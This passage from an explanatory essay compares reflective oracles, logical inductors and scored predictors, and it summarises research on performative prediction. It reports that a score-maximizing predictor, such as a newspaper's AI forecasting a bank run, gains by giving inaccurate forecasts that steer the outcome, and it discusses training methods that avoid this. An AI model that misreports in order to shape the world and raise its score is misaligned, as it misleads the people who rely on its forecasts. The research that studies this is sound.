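A reflective oracle makes the corresponding liar machine behave randomly, so a forecast of 0.8 is the machine's true probability of outputting 1. Each liar sentence about a logical inductor's prices, however, is either true or false, and anyone with enough computing time can find out which by calculating the price. A price of 0.8 is therefore the right probability only for observers who can't do this calculation in time. Similarly, when the reflective universal predictor's forecasts converge to 0.5, each forecast still determines the next bit.

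The oracle is also consistent from the first query, whereas a logical inductor may start with any price for a liar sentence. The prices in the series eventually stay within any given margin of 80 cents, but the theorem doesn't limit how long this takes. The theorem also applies only to an infinite series of sentences that an efficient program can list, so it guarantees nothing about the price of one particular liar sentence on its day.

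Early prices may also break the basic rules of probability. In an example from *Logical Induction*, on day 17 the inductor assigns 1% to one sentence and 12% to the claim that this sentence and another are both true. Dividing 12% by 1% would give a conditional probability of 1,200%, so the definition caps conditional probabilities at 100%.

| Method | Liar with threshold 0.8 | When it is consistent | Can a program compute it? |
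|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective oracle | Answers 1 with probability 0.2, so the liar outputs 1 with probability 0.8 | From the first query | Some oracles, but only in the limit |
| Probabilistic truth predicate | Assigns exactly 0.8 | Immediately | No |
| Logical inductor | Prices converge to 0.8 | In the limit | Yes |

The difference in computation required is just as large for questions that involve no self-reference. If a program calculates a very distant digit of π and outputs 1 if it is a 7, a reflective oracle immediately gives the right answer. A logical inductor assigns a probability of about 10% to an output of 1 until it has had time to work out the digit, provided no efficient method predicts such digits. A real predictor needs to handle this kind of uncertainty, which the oracle does not model.

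Some machines never halt, but the axioms can't prove that they don't. A logical inductor keeps the probability that such a machine halts above zero, but it learns not to expect the machine to halt within any time limit that a program can calculate. A reflective oracle may answer queries about the same machine as if it were certain to output 1.

Logical inductors also need limits on how precisely they can refer to their own forecasts. Suppose a sentence states that the inductor's price for it on some later day will be below 50 cents. The inductor's probability today for the sentence, given that the later price is exactly 50 cents, should be close to 0, because the sentence would then be false. Given only that the later price is extremely close to 50 cents, the probability is roughly 50%. The theorem that an inductor trusts its future judgment therefore uses conditions that change gradually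 around a threshold, much as noise hides the forecaster's exact number.

Garrabrant and colleagues' inductor is computable but not practical. They acknowledge that it uses resources inefficiently, doesn't select which questions to work on, and has poor convergence bounds.

### Why a scored predictor may avoid the fixed point

A predictor that can find a consistent forecast may still have an incentive to report something else. A reflective oracle is consistent by definition, but people usually train or pay real predictors according to a score. A scoring rule assigns a score to each combination of forecast and outcome. It is strictly proper if a predictor that can't affect the outcome gets the highest expected score only by reporting its true belief. The quadratic rule, for example, gives 1 − (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

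Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, studied forecasts that affect the outcome they predict. They describe this influence with a function f, where f(p) is the event's true probability after the predictor reports p. An honest forecast is a fixed point of f.

Suppose that when the predictor forecasts p, the true probability of the event is f(p) = 0.3 + 0.25 × (p − 0.3). The only fixed point is 0.3, and a change in the forecast moves the true probability by a quarter as much. The predictor's expected quadratic score is 0.775 + 0.2p − 0.5p², which is highest at p = 0.2.

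| Report | True probability after the report | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.79 |
| 0.2 | 0.275 | 0.795 |

The report of 0.2 is wrong by 0.075, which adds 0.075², or about 0.006, to the predictor's expected loss. But it also lowers the true probability from 0.3 to 0.275, which makes the event easier to predict and reduces the expected loss by about 0.011. The predictor therefore scores better with an inaccurate forecast, even though it has access to f and could report the fixed point.

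Treutlein, Hudson and Oesterheld (2022), in *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, explain this by comparing a scored predictor to a trader. A trader who holds many shares that pay out if an event happens may buy more at a small loss if buying makes the event more likely, because that raises the value of the shares they already hold. They then stop buying at a price that no longer matches their belief.

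For every strictly proper rule, not just the quadratic one, Oesterheld and colleagues construct a world whose only fixed point isn't the best report. They also prove that if f is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, then with probability 1 no fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 is the best report. The error is limited, though, and for the quadratic rule with two outcomes it is at most the maximum slope of f times the report's distance from 1/2. In the example, this bound is 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075, which equals the actual error.

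They also simulated forecasts with five possible outcomes, where f was a random linear function. Of 1,000 runs, 948 finished in the time allowed. The best report was on average 0.100 away from the true probabilities it produced, and 0.152 away from the fixed point. (These are straight-line distances between lists of five probabilities.)

With only two outcomes, a special scoring rule can make the error as small as we like if we know how strongly forecasts can influence events. But the stakes then vary enormously between forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy when the forecast is near 2/3, but only a few cents when it is near 1/2. They prove that any rule with very small errors has this problem. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

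### Which fixed point a score favors

The choice between several fixed points also stops being neutral. In an example from the same paper, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and

f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1) × (p − 0.6) × (p − 0.9).

The fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Under the quadratic rule, honest forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 both have an expected score of 0.91, while 0.6 has an expected score of 0.76. The score therefore gives a predictor limited to honest forecasts no reason to favor a fairly safe bank over a probable run.

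If the predictor can report any number, its best report is 1. The true probability of a run is then 0.946, which is also the expected score. The best forecast on the calm side is about 0.03 and scores 0.922. The predictor would therefore report that a run is certain, although a forecast of 0.1 would have been accurate and kept the risk of a run at 10%.

Treutlein, Hudson and Oesterheld prove that a scoring rule that treats both outcomes alike always favors the more extreme of two fixed points. Other rules can favor whichever outcome their designer chooses. These results matter for proposals to make AI safer by building systems that only answer questions, because a system that maximizes its score would still try to influence the world through its answers.

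### Training that ignores its own influence

Another approach holds the outcome probabilities fixed while choosing the forecast. The predictor publishes a forecast, and we observe the results, retrain the predictor as if the forecast had no influence on them, and repeat. In the linear example, a predictor that starts at 0.9 moves to 0.45, then 0.3375, then about 0.309, and converges to the fixed point 0.3. *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* (Treutlein and Hudson) studies training methods of this kind.

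In the bank example, retraining leads to 0.1 from any starting forecast below 0.6 and to 0.9 from any above it. The predictor doesn't steer toward either one to raise its score. Retraining can also fail to settle. If f(p) = 1 − p, a predictor that starts at 0.9 alternates between 0.9 and 0.1 forever, although moving only halfway to f(p) each time would take it to 0.5 in one step.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that gradient descent with the outcome probabilities held fixed also leads to fixed points under suitable conditions. Prediction markets come close to a fixed point if each trader has little influence on the price. For repeated forecasts, Oesterheld and colleagues define a form of regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds if and only if the total prediction error does.

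This distinction applies to language models too. Their usual training loss is the log loss on the next piece of text, which is the negative of a strictly proper score. If the text already exists, the model's forecasts can't change it, so the score rewards honest forecasts. The incentive changes if training rewards accurate forecasts that people read and act on before the outcome is known.

Other proposals change how predictors are scored. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds audits to a model of yes-or-no forecasts and constructs a simple class of scoring rules that discourage manipulation. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) considers predictors that forecast what would happen under each of several possible actions, so that someone can use the forecasts to choose one. The predictors compete in a zero-sum game. A predictor has less reason to make the world easier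 to predict, because doing so helps its rival just as much.

The reflective universal predictor has no such incentive, because it doesn't choose its forecasts to maximize a score. Its accuracy therefore doesn't show that a predictor trained on scores would be honest.

### Useful limit or misleading ideal

The best argument for the theory is that builders can compare their systems with it. Garrabrant and colleagues expect practical systems to rely on approximations, but think scientists can more easily make those systems reliable if they can relate them to ideal algorithms known to behave well. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* presents its self-predicting agents as an appealing theoretical model of current AI agents built on foundation models, because foundation models also predict both actions and observations.

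One way to compare a real predictor with the ideal one is to check how much a simple correction would have reduced the log loss of its past forecasts, since Kusum's bound limits this reduction for the ideal predictor. If events to which a real predictor gives 70% happen 80% of the time, changing these forecasts to 80% would reduce log loss by about 0.037 bits per forecast, or about 370 bits over 10,000 forecasts. If the bound for this correction is 100 bits, the ideal predictor would have to stop making the error after about 2,700 such forecasts. The bound includes an unknown constant, so it doesn't give an exact standard for real systems, but a total reduction that keeps growing as forecasts accumulate is a clear sign of a flaw.

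The case against the theory is strongest where several fixed points exist. Suppose two forecasters both know how depositors react in the bank example, and each repeatedly replaces its estimate p with f(p). If one starts at 0.59 and the other at 0.61, they end at 0.1 and 0.9. Both final estimates are consistent, and greater precision doesn't make the forecasters agree, since starting at 0.5999 and 0.6001 gives the same results. A common oracle removes this disagreement by assumption, so the ideal is not the limit of increasingly accurate separate predictors.

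The theory also assumes that an agent acts on its forecasts. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, current training of language-model agents usually uses a text-predicting model only as a starting point for reinforcement learning, which adjusts the agent's behavior according to past rewards. An agent trained this way may never forecast what the other players will do. The equilibrium theorem covers agents that best respond to accurate predictions, so it doesn't guarantee that these agents will play an equilibrium, even if the model they started from predicts well.
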